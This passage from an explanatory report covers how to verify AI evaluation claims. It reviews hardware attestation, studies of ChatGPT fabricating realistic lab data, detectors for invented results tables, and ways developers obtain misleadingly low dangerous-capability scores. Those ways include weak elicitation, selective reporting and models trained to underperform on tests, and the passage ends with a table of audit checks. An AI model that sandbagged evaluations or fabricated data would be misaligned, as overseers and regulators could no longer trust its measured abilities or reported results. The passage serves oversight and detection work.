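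*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger design that would put each AI chip and a supervising processor in a sealed case. Tampering with the case would erase the keys that the chip uses to sign its claims. Governments could then verify a model's test score without seeing the model. The design is still a proposal and has several unsolved technical problems.

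Like a signed transcript, attestation can show that a run was genuine but not that it was the only one. To rule out other runs, the verifier would need a count of runs from every machine that could have run the test.

### Fake data made by AI

AI can now supply some of the technical knowledge that forgers often lack. *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, by Frolov and Kravchenko (2026), reports that ChatGPT's data-analysis tool, given ordinary requests, produced a consistent set of charts for a superconducting circuit of the kind used in quantum computers, including noise and sudden jumps. The tool did not need to learn from a large collection of real measurements, because the clearest results follow fairly simple equations.

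They also gave the tool real measurements and asked it to add a peak that would suggest a major discovery, and it changed only a strip a few pixels wide. In another test, they supplied 10 to 15 minutes of background noise from a common laboratory instrument, and the tool generated new noise with exactly the same mix of frequencies. They warn that statistical tests may not catch such fakes, though they didn't test whether other experts could tell the charts from real ones.

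Their advice is to ask for much more data. A paper may show only five to ten datasets out of hundreds or thousands, and the tool lost track of its changes when it had to keep a long series consistent. This is good advice for now, but a more capable AI agent could keep the files consistent by generating them all from one simulation of the device.

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) tried to detect invented results tables in papers about language AI. They compared 1,215 human-written papers with 1,173 that AI models had written without running any experiments. For their main clue, they used a small language model to measure how predictable each table's numbers were compared with its headings. The fake tables had conventional headings but less typical numbers. They also had more repeated values and more neatly ordered columns.

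They set the threshold to flag about 5% of human papers:

| Model that wrote the fake papers | Fakes caught | Human papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, also used to train the detector | 93.3% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2, new to the detector | 21.8% | 5.4% |

The second row better reflects practice, because a checker usually won't know which model the forger used. If 2% of papers were fakes by a model like GPT-5.2, only about 8% of the flags would be right. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables also did poorly, only moderately better than guessing. Huang and colleagues recommend the method only for choosing papers to check by hand.

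In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) are much more optimistic about detection. They compared measurements of an unusual electrical circuit with data from scripts that an AI wrote. In the real data, the voltage, current and resistance departed from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms, as independent measurements should. In the AI's data, the departure was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is just rounding error. When they gave the AI the full experimental procedure, its data had such extreme values that the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the extremes are, was 65.4, compared with 0 or 3 for a bell curve, depending on the convention. Those data scored zero on the team's measure of realism.

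They conclude that language models can't generate valid data for experiments beyond what they learned in training. One circuit is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Adding separate noise to each measurement would also easily hide the near-perfect fit to Ohm's law, and Frolov and Kravchenko showed that ChatGPT can imitate instrument noise. The results are better evidence that careless AI-made data can be easy to catch.

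Tools that detect AI writing don't help identify fabricated transcripts, because an AI wrote most of the genuine ones too. The checker needs to know which model wrote the text and under what instructions. Calculating how probable the text is under a particular model's weights can help to answer that.

### When every number is true

In most of the earlier cases, someone wanted a better result than an honest test would give. AI developers likewise want high scores on benchmarks, but they may gain from low scores on dangerous-capability tests, because a score above the threshold can mean costly safeguards or a delayed release. A developer can get a low score without fabricating any data by running a weak test.

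Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts. It will probably fail if testers allow one attempt, but it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once if they allow ten. Testers can also get a low score by withholding useful tools, setting a short time limit, or testing a version that refuses dangerous requests. An attacker might be more patient or have a way around the refusals.

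Every number from such a test can be genuine. The percentages are possible, the timings make sense, the log is complete and the model wrote every transcript. Rerunning the test would give the same low score, just as reanalysing the swapped blood samples at Semler would give the same results, so only a different, more demanding test can show what the original missed.

Signatories to the EU code must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities and match the resources of the people who might misuse it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). These methods include adjusting the computing time, tools and prompts, and training the model further. A checker can compare the limits in the test with what customers get. If the test allowed 100,000 tokens per task and customers can use a million, the developer should explain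 why. The developer should also explain why if a new model is much better at ordinary programming but no better at hacking.

A selective report can also contain no false statements. A developer might try five setups, get the highest score with the fourth, and report only the other four. The code's requirement to submit all relevant results helps only if the AI Office can find out that a result is missing.

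Someone could also train a model to do badly on tests while keeping its abilities. Petrie and colleagues describe making evaluations robust to such training as "a very difficult open problem". Their sealed chips might be able to verify that nobody had trained the model this way, but doing so without exposing the developer's secrets would also be very difficult.

"Our tests found no dangerous capability" could be literally true even if the tests were weak. Whether the statement was misleading, or made in good faith, depends partly on what the staff knew. Messages, drafts and interviews are better evidence of what they knew than any score. California's law protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they tell the state's attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel.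 Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work well for many kinds of claim, which fits what happened at Able.

The last row of this table is the only check aimed directly at weak testing:

| Check | Records or access needed | Failings it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible percentages | Score, number of tasks and number of passes | Invented or mistyped scores |
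| Spread between runs | Results for each task in repeated runs | Invented runs; changes in the test setup |
| Matching transcripts | A large random sample of transcripts | Copied runs |
| Comparison with other models | Results for each task from several models | Invented results; some deliberate failures |
| Clustering at a threshold | Many nearby scores, including those of unreleased models | Altered scores; retesting until a model falls below the threshold |
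| Token and time arithmetic | Token counts, timings and computing records | Runs that never happened |
| Audit trail | A complete log of runs, changes and deletions | Selective reporting; altered results |
| Outside copies | Earlier records from an evaluator or cloud provider | Later changes and deletions |
| Re-execution | The model, tasks, test setup and scoring method | Scores that the model can't reproduce |
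| Scoring transcripts against the weights | Token probabilities, full instructions and settings | Swapped models; edited transcripts; hidden instructions |
| Hardware attestation | Signed records from the test computer's security chip | Swapped models; forged results |
| A new, stronger test | The model with the fewest safeguards, good tools and enough time | Weak testing; misleadingly low scores |
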